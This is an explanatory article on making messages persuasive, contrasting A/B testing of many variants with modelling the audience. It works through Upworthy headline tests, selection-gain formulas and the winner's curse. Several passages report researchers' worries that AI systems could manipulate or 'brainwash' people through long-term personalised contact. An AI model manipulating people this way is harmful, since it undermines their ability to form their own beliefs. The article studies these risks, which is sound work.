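# Persuasion by testing many variants compared with persuasion by modelling the audience

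## Two ways to make a message more persuasive

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. Advertisers, political campaigns, charities and governments practise it, and they can make a message more persuasive in two ways. They can send out several versions and keep whichever gets the best response, or they can find out what their readers believe and want, and write for them. Artificial intelligence makes both easier. A language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, can write a thousand versions of an advertisement in an afternoon. It can also talk with one person for an hour and adjust as it goes. People who worry about AI persuasion disagree about which of these abilities is the dangerous one.

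Suppose a city's health department has a reminder letter about flu vaccination that has little effect. One employee writes ten new versions, such as a shorter one, one with a nurse's photograph and one with a deadline in bold. The department sends each version to a random 2,000 residents, waits six weeks, and then sends everybody else the version that led to the most vaccinations. It doesn't need to know why that version worked best. Another employee telephones thirty residents who skipped last year's vaccination and learns that most of them work shifts and think the clinics close at five. That employee writes a single letter that opens with the clinics' evening hours.

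Each of the ten letters is a *variant*, one of several versions of a message with the same purpose. Counting vaccinations and keeping the winner is *blind selection*, which means choosing among variants only by measured response, with no account of why people respond. The telephone calls led to *model-driven persuasion*, which means writing or choosing a message by predicting how a particular audience or person will respond. The model can be a person's hunch or a piece of software. Either approach can go wrong. Thirty phone calls can mislead, and testing can't add evening hours to the message if none of the ten letters mentions them.

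### How to tell whether a message worked

The department's ten-letter trial is an *A/B test*, a randomised experiment that shows different variants to comparable groups of people and compares a measured outcome. The name comes from the simplest case, which has two variants, A and B. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so apart from the letter they received, they differ only by chance.

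Online publishers constantly test variants of a message, usually to see which gets the most clicks. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) describes how Upworthy, an American media site, tested several headlines for each story. One of its tests compared three headlines about gas drilling in New York. The one about the state's water supply got 15 clicks from 2,675 showings, the one that promised a way to help in under five minutes got 19 from 2,639, and the one that mentioned Yoko Ono got 34 from 2,734. Their *click-through rates*, or clicks divided by showings, were 0.56, 0.72 and 1.24 per cent. Upworthy's practice was to show the winner to the rest of its readers, though with counts this small, some of the winner's lead may be luck. Other publishers, including Yahoo News and the *New York Times*, have used a *bandit algorithm*, a procedure that shifts traffic towards better-performing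 variants while the test is still running, so that fewer people see the weaker ones.

A click-through rate measures how well a headline attracts clicks. Upworthy's readers saw the article only after they clicked, so the rate doesn't measure how the article affected their opinions. A message's *persuasive effect* is the difference in average opinion, vote intention or behaviour between people who got the message and a *control group* who didn't. Some people get vaccinated without any letter, so the health department needs a control group of residents whom it picks at random and sends nothing. If 43 per cent of the people who got the letter go for their vaccination and 40 per cent of the control group do, the letter's persuasive effect is three percentage points. This is also a 7.5 per cent rise on the base of 40, a figure that people selling the letter may prefer because it looks larger.

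Upworthy had no control group and didn't need one to measure clicks, since nobody can click on a headline they never saw. But if the department tested ten letters without a control group, it would learn only which letter did best. Even that letter might have had no effect, and all ten might have put people off.

### Thought in the writing and thought in the choosing

People can think about the audience both when they produce the variants and when they choose among them. Upworthy's editors wrote headlines using whatever they knew of their readers and then, as Ye and colleagues recount, tested only the most promising ones. Only the final choice relied purely on trial and error. Most real testing also draws on ideas about the audience. Even the flu letter with the deadline in bold came from somebody's theory about deadlines. So when a test yields a large gain, some of the credit belongs to the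 writers, but the test alone can't show how much.

The mixing goes in the other direction too. A sensible department would add the letter about evening hours to the trial as an eleventh variant, because the employee who made the calls could be wrong. Feedback also gradually changes what people write. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes American politicians who learned to be less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. A politician who has watched a few hundred posts succeed or flop has a rough model of the audience, even if they can't put it into words.

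The word "blind" comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued in 1960 that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention, in which people produce ideas without knowing which will work, try them, and keep the ones that do. Simonton (2022) points out in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that Campbell never required the ideas to be random. Campbell later tried the word "unjustified" instead, but it was not widely adopted. He applied "blind" to how ideas are produced, whereas an ordinary A/B test is blind in how it chooses between variants.

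Simonton also treats foresight as a matter of degree, with a number from 0 to 1 for how much a person knows about an idea's usefulness before trying it. Zero is ignorance, about 0.5 is an educated guess, and 1 is full expertise. Persuaders spread out along a similar range:

1. Random recombination. A program shuffles openings, pictures and slogans, and whatever gets a response survives. Some children's video comes close to this. Bridle, in *The nightmare videos of children's YouTube*, follows the "Finger Family Song" from a 2007 upload with a mere 200,000 views to copies all over the site a few years later.
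2. Human-written variants chosen by test, as at Upworthy.
3. Variants chosen by a *reward model*, which is a model trained on past responses to score how well a new message will do. Ye and colleagues trained one on Upworthy's old tests so that it could rank headlines before any reader saw them.
4. Messages written for a group, such as the letter for shift workers. *Targeting* belongs here as well: choosing which ready-made message each group or person receives.
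5. A conversation adapted to one person. This is the far end of *personalisation*, changing a message according to information about the individual who receives it. The persuader can ask questions, listen to the answers and change course.

The reward model is hard to classify because it predicts how people will respond, as a model of the audience would, but may rely only on correlations between words and clicks. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what another person knows and wants and to use it to predict or influence what they do. The associative kind maps cues to behaviour, while the causal kind treats beliefs and desires as the causes of behaviour. Someone with the causal kind can work out what would happen if they told a listener something that nobody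 has tried telling anyone before. A headline scorer seems associative. Holding a conversation doesn't guarantee the causal kind either, because a chatbot can give the same five arguments to each of a thousand people.

### Feedback and scale, or understanding

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, argues in *Persuasion Tools* (2020) that AI persuasion could do serious harm well before any machine has general intelligence. Campaigns and advertisers already use focus groups, A/B tests and demographic data, and he expects these methods to improve as data and language models do. Many persuasive strategies work only in one particular version on one particular kind of person. No human has enough attempts to find that version, but a system with records of millions of conversations does. Kokotajlo imagines a system that has learned to challenge the listener on a certain point,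 sympathise, change the subject, and return a week later with the real argument. This persuades half of the flustered listeners, compared with a baseline of a tenth. Finding such a sequence takes data and many attempts, but it does not obviously require a theory of why embarrassment makes people easier to persuade.

The old propagandists had slow and noisy feedback, while the new tools can "learn constantly, from the entire population". Kokotajlo predicts gradual progress with improving defences, and does not expect the tools to drive the world mad. But he argues that if a tool makes one side's ideas spread even 10 per cent better, ideologies will get a firmer grip on their followers and societies will get worse at noticing their problems. The post mainly makes the case for blind selection, but one of its six kinds of tool relies on modelling the audience. This is a "coach" that knows everything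 about a target and advises a human persuader on what to say next.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018), in *Is Clickbait Destroying Our General Intelligence?*, goes further and describes a process that needs neither a persuader nor any understanding of the audience. He hypothesises that the internet selects ideas harder than older media did, and from a larger population, and that under enough pressure the most appealing ideas will beat those that anyone has even slightly optimised for something else. The resulting harm differs from the one campaigns and governments might intend, because this selection favours whatever spreads, and the particular opinion a government wants its citizens to hold may not spread.

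Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, stands somewhere between the two camps. In the 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, quoted in Computing's *Social media*, Russell said that the algorithms that fill social media feeds were more successful than any dictator at changing what people take in, and that they "don't even know that humans exist or have minds". Their success supports Kokotajlo. But Russell also warned that more sophisticated algorithms could manipulate people far more effectively, which suggests that being unable to model minds limits the current ones.

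Whether such an algorithm *manipulates* anyone is a separate dispute. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* explains why few philosophers accept manipulation without intention. A man three months sober may suddenly crave a drink because a stranger in a restaurant looks like his former partner, but it would be odd to accuse the stranger of manipulating him. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes an approach to the related case of deception that defines it by the false beliefs it produces. This avoids having to decide what a program intends, but risks losing some useful analytical tools. Estimating how far a message moves people doesn't require knowing the sender's intention, because a control group measures the effect the same way whatever that intention was.

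The most prominent statement of the opposing view is Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that much more powerful versions of today's models would probably be capable of "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people" if they took part in people's daily lives and could model and influence them for months or years. He shares the common worry about TikTok as a channel for Chinese propaganda but thinks an AI agent that had got to know someone over years would be far more powerful. He expects countermeasures to work only if they use comparably powerful AI.

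As evidence, Amodei cites "AI psychosis" and "AI girlfriends", examples of the hold that chatbots already have over some users. But if present models can do this, long contact and a habit of agreeing with people may be enough to produce that hold, without any deep understanding. The scenario also combines intelligence, knowledge of the person, and time, which are advantages a persuader could have separately.

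In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes (2021) suspects that friends and partners influence people's views much more than media do, and that persuasion today is limited by the supply of personal attention. An AI companion could remove that limit without being superhuman at anything. On feedback, Barnes leans towards Kokotajlo's view. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay people to take part in 30 million ten-minute chats and report their opinions afterwards, and much of the skill of persuading most people may consist of standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and a show of belonging to the right group. But Barnes also grants that a persuader who knows the causal structure of someone's beliefs can target messages better, and gives a reason to doubt that either approach would make persuasion easy, which is that people who were easy to manipulate would have done badly in the ancestral environment.

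Part of the disagreement is about what counts as dangerous. Barnes sets a high bar for "highly competent persuasion": a person who has been warned that an AI may lie and try to manipulate them, and who talks to it for as long as they like, must have an even chance of coming away trusting it above their other sources for at least the next few days. The brainwashing Amodei describes is well past that bar, while the harms Kokotajlo describes begin far below it. An advertising campaign that reliably moved an election by one percentage point would confirm much of what Kokotajlo fears without supporting or weakening Amodei's claim.

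If feedback and scale are enough to make a message more persuasive, variants of the same message should differ a good deal in their real effects, because the gain from choosing the best one depends on how much they differ and how accurately the test measures the difference. The winning variants should change votes, purchases or lasting beliefs as well as clicks. Systems with little understanding of people should also learn harmful tactics from audience response alone.

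If persuasion depends mainly on understanding the listener, a message fitted to the person should beat the best single message that testing can find, which is much harder than beating an untested generic message. The effect should shrink when the persuader has no personal information about the listener. A more capable model should also persuade better than a weaker one when both have the same feedback, facts and time with the listener.

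Most studies of AI persuasion measure people's opinions before and after a chat with a model. Moore and colleagues explain why this design can't show whether the model persuaded people by modelling them. It may have used memorised arguments, stock rhetoric or facts that were new to the listener. In their own experiments, they tell some persuaders what the listener knows and wants, while others have to find out. Even if such experiments can separate persuasion by modelling the audience from persuasion by testing variants, the distinction might not last long, because a system trained on the outcomes of millions of conversations could learn to model its listeners without being designed to.

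## How much selection can gain in theory

The gain from choosing the best variant depends on how much the variants differ and how accurately the persuader can tell which are better. A short formula combines these with the number of variants:

gain = τ × r × m(N)

The gain is the true effect of the chosen variant minus that of the average variant. The *spread of true effects*, τ, is the standard deviation of the variants' effects with measurement noise removed. The *selection accuracy*, r, is the correlation between the true effects and the scores the persuader chooses by. It is 1 if the scores rank the variants perfectly and 0 if they are useless. The term m(N) is the expected value of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

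If scores and true effects both follow bell curves and are related in a straight line, a variant that scores one standard deviation above average is on average r × τ better than the average variant, and one that scores two above is 2 × r × τ better. The persuader picks the highest of N scores, which is on average m(N) standard deviations above the mean, so the formula gives an expected gain of m(N) × r × τ.

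The expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution, m(N), is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. The first ten variants therefore provide almost half the gain of a thousand, and if a program writes a thousand advertisements, the last 900 add much less than the first 100. These figures also require the variants to be independent. A thousand near-copies of one letter would gain little from selection because τ, the standard deviation of the variants' effects, would be tiny.

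Krieger, Lodish and Hu (2016), in *An Integrated Procedure to Pretest and Select Advertising Campaigns for TV*, ran this calculation backwards. They asked nine senior marketing executives how much a brand would gain from testing its advertising. The best guess for a brand with $500 million in sales was about $27 million in profit. They divided this by 0.56, the value for two campaigns, to get a standard deviation of about $49 million between campaigns. They acknowledge that nine people's guesses are weak evidence, but conclude that, across a range of realistic values, advertisers test too few campaigns.

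### One scale for tests, experts and models

The accuracy of an A/B test depends on how noisy it is. Each variant's score is its true effect plus an error, whose typical size is the *standard error*, s. The scores therefore have a variance of τ² + s², of which only τ² is real, and the correlation between score and true effect is

r = τ / √(τ² + s²)

When s equals τ, r is 0.71, and when s is three times τ, r falls to 0.32. Quadrupling the number of people who see each variant halves s.

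An expert who ranks the letters by reading them also has an r, which is the correlation between the expert's predictions and the true effects. So does a language model or a reward model. The formula gives the same gain for an expert with an r of 0.5 as for a test with an r of 0.5, though their costs may differ, so it can be used to compare blind selection with modelling the audience.

The true effects must be on the outcome the persuader cares about. Krieger and colleagues assign their pretests a validity as well as a reliability, because a precise test can still measure the wrong thing. If a test ranks headlines by clicks but the persuader wants votes, its r for votes is its r for clicks multiplied by the correlation between the headlines' true effects on clicks and their true effects on votes, provided the test's errors are pure noise.

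### Ten political advertisements

Political advertising provides realistic numbers. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) estimated from American campaigns' own tests that the average advertisement in the 2020 presidential race moved vote choice by 0.85 percentage points, with a τ of 0.34. About 717 people saw each advertisement. Suppose that voters' answers still vary with a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for characteristics such as party and age. The standard error for each advertisement is then 15/√717, or 0.56 points, which is larger than the differences the test is meant to find. The control group adds error too, but it adds the same error to every advertisement, so the ranking doesn't change.

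The test's accuracy is then 0.34/√(0.34² + 0.56²), or 0.52. Picking the winner from ten advertisements gains 0.34 × 0.52 × 1.54, or about 0.27 points, so the campaign can expect to run an advertisement worth 1.12 points instead of 0.85. With perfect measurement, the gain would be 0.52 points.

Suppose the campaign makes 100 advertisements but still has only 7,170 people to test them on. Each advertisement gets about 72 viewers, the standard error rises to 1.77 points, and r falls to 0.19. The gain is only 0.16 points, although there are ten times as many advertisements to choose from. With this many people, the best number of advertisements to test is about nine.

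| How the campaign chooses | Advertisements | r | Gain over the average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect measurement | 10 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Test with 717 people each | 10 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Test with 72 people each | 100 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Test with 717 people each | 100 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Prediction alone | 10 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Prediction alone | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Prediction picks 10 of 1,000, then a test with 717 people each | 1,000 | 0.25, then about 0.51 | 0.48 |

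The predictor in the last three rows is hypothetical. Its r is only 0.25, and on ten advertisements it gains half as much as the test. But it needs no viewers, so it can score a thousand drafts, and then it gains as much as the test does on ten. Using it to choose which ten drafts to test gains nearly as much as the two methods' separate gains added together, because those ten still differ almost as much as the original drafts did. A weak model of the audience can therefore be useful alongside a good test, as long as drafts are cheap to produce.

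All these figures are sensitive to τ. Hewitt and colleagues' 95 per cent interval for it runs from 0.14 to 0.50, and the ten-advertisement test gains 0.05 points at the low end and 0.51 at the high end. A smaller spread lowers the gain both by bringing the best advertisement closer to the average and by making it harder to identify. The assumed 15 points matters less. Using 10 instead would raise the gain to 0.35, and using 20 would lower it to 0.22.

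Picking the top scorer is better on average than picking at random, even though a test this noisy will rarely find a significant difference between any two advertisements. The lack of a significant difference would be a good reason not to publish a theory about why the winner won, but the campaign has to run one of the ten anyway. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) contrasts ordinary significance testing with a "return-aware" approach, which aims to get the most total benefit from a programme of experiments.

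Choosing a test's size to maximise expected profit can give a very different answer from the textbook calculation. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, imagine a firm with 1,000 branches and an idea that will probably lose money. If a trial in all 1,000 branches would cost 1 per cent of revenue, the best trial uses 110 branches, and the firm can expect to gain 0.16 per cent of revenue after costs. The textbook method uses 890 branches and requires a result significant at the 5 per cent level, and a firm that follows it should expect to lose about half a per cent of revenue. With other numbers, the textbook test could be too small instead of too big.

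### Converting pair accuracy into r

Studies of experts and language models often report how frequently they pick the better of two messages, and not a correlation. If predictions and true effects jointly follow a normal distribution, the share of pairs ranked correctly, P, and r are related by

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. Take two messages at random. The difference between their predicted effects and the difference between their true effects are themselves normal, with the same correlation r, and the predictor is right whenever the two differences have the same sign. The formula gives the probability of that. Solving for r gives r = sin(π × (P − 1/2)).

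Someone who picks the better of two advertisements 55 per cent of the time has an r of 0.16. Sixty per cent corresponds to 0.31, two-thirds to 0.50 and 75 per cent to 0.71. These correlations are higher than most people would guess from the percentages, because many pairs are nearly tied and even a good judge gets about half of those wrong. Those mistakes also reduce the gain very little. The test with 717 people per advertisement ranks only 67 per cent of pairs correctly, yet it captures about half of the possible gain.

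Two features of real studies distort the conversion. First, studies usually treat the winner of a noisy test as the right answer, which makes the converted r too low. If a predictor agrees with the test on 55 per cent of pairs, its correlation with the test's results is 0.16. Provided its errors are unrelated to the test's, its correlation with the true effects is 0.16 divided by the test's own r. If the test's r is 0.52, the predictor's correlation with the true effects is 0.30, almost twice its correlation with the test's results. Second, researchers often drop pairs with no clear winner. The remaining pairs are easier, so the conversion gives too high an r for ordinary choices.

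### Why winners disappoint

In the ten-advertisement test, the winner's measured effect will average 1.86 points, but its true effect will average 1.12. The *winner's curse* is this tendency of a test's best-scoring variant to look better than it is. It arises because most winners are partly good and partly lucky. If all ten advertisements were equally effective, the top one would still score 0.86 points above the average. With 100 advertisements and 72 viewers each, the winner would appear to move voters by 5.4 points but would really move them by 1.0.

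The remedy is *shrinkage*, which means pulling a result towards the average of comparable messages. When the true effects follow a bell curve, Azevedo, Mao and colleagues give the best estimate as a weighted average:

estimate = w × measured effect + (1 − w) × average effect

The weight w is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the variants, τ²/(τ² + s²), which equals r². In the example w is 0.27, so the winner's 1.86 points shrink to 0.27 × 1.86 + 0.73 × 0.85 = 1.12. A more accurate test has a weight closer to 1, so its scores need less correction.

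An organisation with a record of earlier tests can use it to estimate the average and the spread. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) at Meta tried this on 167 experiments that the company had run twice. Taking the results at face value gave an average error of 0.00128, on a scale where 1 means no effect. Standard shrinkage reduced the error to 0.00112, and a version that lets the amount of shrinkage differ between experiments reduced it to 0.00101, about a fifth less than at face value.

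Shrinkage improves the forecast but often leaves the choice unchanged. If every variant had the same number of viewers, all the scores shrink in proportion and the winner stays on top. The winner can change only if it had fewer viewers than its rivals, because results from smaller samples shrink more. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the problems a persuader may want to solve. In the example, the winner's measured effect exceeds its own true effect by 0.74 points on average, and exceeds the true effect of the best advertisement in the set by 0.49. The difference, 0.25 points, is *regret*, which is what the campaign loses because it sometimes picks the wrong advertisement.

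In the simulations, no correction was best for every purpose. The uncorrected scores did well at minimising regret, because all the data goes into finding the winner. Choosing the winner with one part of the data and measuring it with another was better for estimating the winner's own effect when the variants barely differed. But corrections like this make the estimate noisier, so a firm that wants proof that a new message beats its current one may be unable to get it, even when the new message is better.

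Because of the winner's curse, the reported gains from winning messages overstate the power of blind selection, especially when the tests were small and there were many variants. A 40 per cent improvement in a test of fifty headlines may be mostly luck. The only safe evidence is an estimate shrunk toward the average or a fresh test of the winner against another message.

### Many rounds of selection

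A campaign can also use the winner as the starting point for ten new versions and test again. Animal breeders do the same with cattle, and they predict the result with the *breeder's equation*:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the herd's average on a measured trait, such as milk yield. Heritability is the share of that trait's variation that passes to the offspring, and the response is how far the next generation's average rises.

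For advertisements, the selection differential is the winner's measured lead, which averages 1.01 points in the example. If new versions keep everything that made the winner good, the heritability is 0.27, the share of measured variation that is real. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 0.27 points. The gain formula gives the same result because it is the breeder's equation for one round in which only the winner has descendants.

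Repeating the test gains far more than enlarging the first round. If the new versions average as good as their parent and differ from each other as much as the original ten did, each round adds another 0.27 points. Five rounds add 1.36 points and use 35,850 people. Testing fifty advertisements on the same number of people in one round would gain 0.40. Here the theory supports Kokotajlo's fear of tools that learn continuously, since gains from extra variants taper off while gains from extra rounds could keep adding up.

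Later rounds of testing may gain less than the first, because ten edits of a successful advertisement are likely to resemble each other more than ten advertisements by different writers. If the spread in effectiveness halves with each round, the first three rounds gain 0.27, 0.08 and 0.02 points, and the total never exceeds about 0.37. Most changes to a message that works will probably also make it worse, so a sensible campaign keeps the original in the test. An audience that has seen an advertisement five times may also stop responding to whatever made it win the first round.

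Progress stops when new variants no longer differ in their true effects. Each round of tests will still have a winner that appears to lead by 0.86 points, so anyone who adds up those leads will believe the campaign keeps improving.

Selection can produce further gains when a new message differs in substance, like the flu letter with the clinics' evening hours. Such a message can arise by chance, but a writer who understands the audience is more likely to produce one. In the formula, such a writer can raise the average of all the variants, which adds the same amount to the result before any testing, and can raise τ by contributing more varied ideas.

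### Different messages for different people

So far the campaign has sent everyone the same winning message. Targeting can do better only if people differ in which message works best on them. It isn't enough for some people to be easier to persuade than others. If young voters respond twice as strongly as old ones to every message, the same message is best for both.

Let ω be the standard deviation of the part of an advertisement's effect that is special to one group, after subtracting the advertisement's average effect on everybody and the group's average response to all the advertisements. Within any one group, true effects then have a spread of √(τ² + ω²). With perfect measurement, giving each group its own best advertisement gains an extra

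(√(τ² + ω²) − τ) × m(N)

over giving everyone the best single one. For ten advertisements and a τ of 0.34, this is 0.06 points if ω is half of τ, and 0.22 points if they are equal. If ω is zero, it is nothing.

With real measurements, most of this gain disappears. If the voters are split into four equal groups, each advertisement has only about 179 viewers per group. When ω is half of τ, a campaign that picks the top-scoring advertisement in each group gains 0.19 points, less than the 0.27 it would gain by picking one advertisement for everyone. Picking separately gains more only when ω is at least nine-tenths of τ. A better method combines each advertisement's overall result with a shrunken version of its result in the group. On average, this never does worse than picking a single winner, but the extra gain is less than 0.01 points when ω is half of τ, and 0.05 when they are equal.

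Dividing people more finely makes the problem worse. A persuader who wants the best of ten advertisements for one particular voter can't run a randomised trial on that voter, and has to predict the response from what is known about them. Call the accuracy of those predictions q, the correlation between the predicted and the real personal part of the effect. The total gain over the average advertisement is then

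m(N) × √(τ²r² + ω²q²)

The total gain is the square root of the sum of the two parts' squares, so the smaller part adds little to the larger. With an r of 0.52, an ω equal to τ and a q of 0.2, the total is 0.29 points, compared with 0.27 without any personal data. Doubling the 0.27 with a q of 0.5 would require an ω almost twice τ, which means the personal part of an advertisement's effect would have to vary far more than advertisements vary in overall quality.

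This is a demanding standard for targeting, but it applies only to choosing among ready-made messages. Someone who writes a new message for each listener isn't limited to the ten in the set, and in a conversation the persuader can discover an objection that no advertisement addressed. The formula can still describe the result as a higher average effect, but it can't predict how much higher.

### If a few variants are far better than the rest

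If the quality of messages is normally distributed, only about one variant in 30,000 would be at least four standard deviations better than average. If messages are more like books or songs, where a few hits do vastly better than everything else, the figures above understate what a large search can find.

Statisticians call such distributions *fat-tailed*. In the simplest kind, the chance that a variant's effect exceeds some large value x is proportional to 1/x^α, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. With an α of 2, effects above 20 are a quarter as common as effects above 10. The expected effect of the best of N variants grows roughly as N^(1/α). Going from ten variants to a thousand multiplies the best one's expected lead over the average by nearly five when α is 3, compared with roughly two under a normal distribution.

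Fat tails also change how a persuader should divide a fixed number of viewers among tests. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) studies a firm that can adopt every idea that turns out to be good. If the tails are thin, the firm should run a few large tests, because a small one is too noisy to overturn its prior view that an idea isn't worth adopting. If the tails are fat enough, it should run many small tests, because most of the value comes from a few enormous successes that even a small test can detect.

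The draft *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) puts the dividing line at an α of 3 and explains it with a rough calculation. Suppose the firm adopts only ideas whose results are at least five standard errors above the mean. It will then catch nearly every idea whose true effect is more than seven standard errors above the mean. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of people, n, so larger tests lower this threshold. The total value of the ideas above it, per idea tested, is proportional to n^((α−1)/2).

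With an α of 2, doubling the number of people per idea raises the value by 41 per cent, while testing twice as many ideas doubles it, so it is better to run many small tests. With an α of 5, doubling the people per idea quadruples the value, so it is better to test fewer ideas on more people each. With an α of 3, the two strategies work equally well.

A persuader who needs only one winner faces a stricter condition. If 7,170 people have to cover more and more advertisements, the largest error in the test grows slightly faster than the square root of N. The best true effect grows in proportion to N^(1/α), so it keeps up only if α is below 2. If α is above 2, noise eventually hides the best advertisement, as it did with 100 advertisements. If α is below 2, testing more variants always helps, but τ × r × m(N) no longer applies because the distribution has no finite standard deviation to use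 as τ. Azevedo and colleagues' estimates of α for changes to Microsoft's Bing search engine fall between 1 and 2.

The right amount of shrinkage also depends on how the true effects are distributed. Under a normal distribution, every result should shrink toward the average by the same proportion. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) shows that under fat tails, a modest success should shrink almost to the average, because typical ideas do so little that it was probably luck, while a spectacular one should barely shrink. A persuader who wrongly assumes a normal distribution will therefore discount the rare extraordinary message too heavily.

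Gross used a model published in 1972 to suggest that advertisers should spend less on airtime and more on getting several independent sources to develop different, competing campaigns. The model assumed that campaigns' effectiveness follows a normal distribution. In *The Value of Competition Among Agencies in Developing Ad Campaigns*, O'Connor and colleagues (1996) found that responses to consumer advertisements were strongly skewed, and that adding this skew to Gross's model strengthened the case for competition.

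The cost of making variants limits how many a campaign can test. Hewitt and colleagues use practitioners' estimates of $15,000 to produce a political advertisement and $2.50 for each person who tests it. At those prices, ten advertisements with 717 viewers each would cost $150,000 to make and about $18,000 to test. A campaign that wanted a thousand advertisements would therefore run out of money long before it ran short of viewers. Production costs limit headline testing much less, because headlines cost almost nothing to write.

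## What headline and website tests show about clicks

Upworthy's headline tests are now open to researchers. Good Worldwide, which merged with Upworthy in 2017, shared the records with Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021), who published them in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. The archive holds 32,487 experiments from January 2013 to April 2015, with 150,817 variants in total. Upworthy's software assigned a variant to a visitor 538 million times, and visitors clicked 8.2 million times. Ye and colleagues calculate that the average variant got 3,569 views and 54 clicks, a click-through rate of 1.52 per cent.

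Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) report in *Negativity drives online news consumption* that Upworthy's editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story and then tested a handful of them. A variant could also include a picture. During a test, editors watched the counts on a dashboard and stopped when they felt they knew enough, without having calculated beforehand how many readers they needed. The dashboard's "significance" column, which was unrelated to statistical significance, compared a variant's clicks with those of earlier variants on the same pages, using a formula that the engineers kept changing.

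Upworthy's editors could rewrite the headlines and test again if they disliked the results. Matias and colleagues report that editors sometimes published a variant other than the top scorer, so even the final choice could depend on editorial judgment.

A "view" in these data means only that a page containing the variant loaded. Some variants sat at the bottom of the page, where many visitors never scrolled, so the click-through rate among people who saw the headline must have been higher than 1.52 per cent. Comparisons within a test are still fair if its variants alternated in the same positions.

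### Two winners with the same lead

In the test about New York's water, the Yoko Ono headline got 34 clicks and the other two got 19 and 15, so its click-through rate was 48 per cent above the average of the three. If all three headlines had been equally attractive, clicks this uneven would occur in about one test in sixty. A real difference is therefore likely, but an archive of 32,487 tests would contain about 500 results like this even if headlines made no difference.

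The size of the lead is much less certain than the fact that there was one. With about 2,700 views per headline, the best of three equally good headlines would finish about 18 per cent above the average by chance alone. The Yoko Ono headline beat the runner-up by 0.52 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly zero to 1.05.

Ye and colleagues give another example. A headline offering a cartoon for people who are afraid of gay people got 120 clicks from 4,155 views, and one telling readers that having an older brother makes them more likely to be gay got 41 from 4,080. The winner was again 48 per cent above the test's average, but this time luck is not a plausible explanation, because the gap between the two headlines is six times its standard error.

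The cartoon and Yoko Ono headlines both led by 48 per cent in the raw figures, but shrinkage reduces Yoko Ono's lead more. If the true click-through rates of headlines for the same story have a standard deviation of 20 per cent of their average, the cartoon's lead shrinks to 37 per cent and Yoko Ono's to 23 per cent. Yoko Ono's lead shrinks to 9 per cent if the standard deviation is only 10 per cent of the average, and to 32 per cent if it is 30 per cent.

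### The tests that were not random

In December 2024, Matias and colleagues reported in a correction that Upworthy's site had probably failed to assign headlines at random between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014, which may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22 per cent of the archive. Two outside researchers, Dean Eckles and Garrett Johnson, had noticed that variants in the same test had suspiciously unequal numbers of views.

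The likely cause was a cache, a service that stores copies of web pages so that a busy site doesn't have to rebuild them for every visitor. Upworthy's software was choosing variants at random, but the cache seems to have stored a page with one variant and served it to everybody for a while before moving on to the next. *TEA-Time* (2026) attributes the fault to a misconfigured cache at Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for other sites.

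The cache fault matters because Upworthy's audience changed from hour to hour. Its staff told Matias and colleagues that when a story about a celebrity spread on social media, that person's admirers could briefly make up most of the visitors in a test. Proper randomisation would spread those admirers across the headlines, but the cache fault may send nearly all of them to one headline, whose click-through rate then partly measures who happened to be visiting. The fault can make equally good headlines look very different, so it would tend to exaggerate the gains from testing.

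Matias and colleagues advise researchers to leave out every test from those months. But at least the three headlines about New York's water had view counts about as equal as random assignment would produce.

### How much better the best headline is

The archive can't show how much better a test does than an editor. It records which variant editors published after a test, but not which one they would have published without it. Upworthy also had no standard headline to use as a baseline. The usual comparison is therefore with the average variant, which is what an editor would get by picking at random from the shortlist. A good editor should do better than that, so this comparison overstates the benefit of testing.

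Robertson and colleagues report raw click-through rates for four more tests. In three of them, which compared four headlines each, the winners were 29, 21 and 28 per cent above the average. Most of each lead could be noise. If each headline had about 3,100 views, the median for the archive, luck alone would produce leads of 20 to 25 per cent at those click-through rates.

About half of Upworthy's headline tests compared four headlines, and in the tests that varied only headlines each one averaged 48 clicks. The gain formula shows how the apparent lead and the real one compare in such a test, for different assumptions about how much headlines really differ:

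| Spread of true click-through rates (τ), as a share of the average | Test's selection accuracy (r) | Winner's apparent lead over the average | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 15% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.57 | 18% | 6% |
| 20% | 0.81 | 25% | 17% |
| 30% | 0.90 | 34% | 28% |

An apparent lead of 18 per cent is therefore mostly luck, while a lead of 34 per cent would be mostly real if it were typical of many tests. The winner's curse shrinks quickly as the spread grows, because the noise stays the same size. But many stories drew far fewer clicks than average, so their tests were less accurate than the table suggests.

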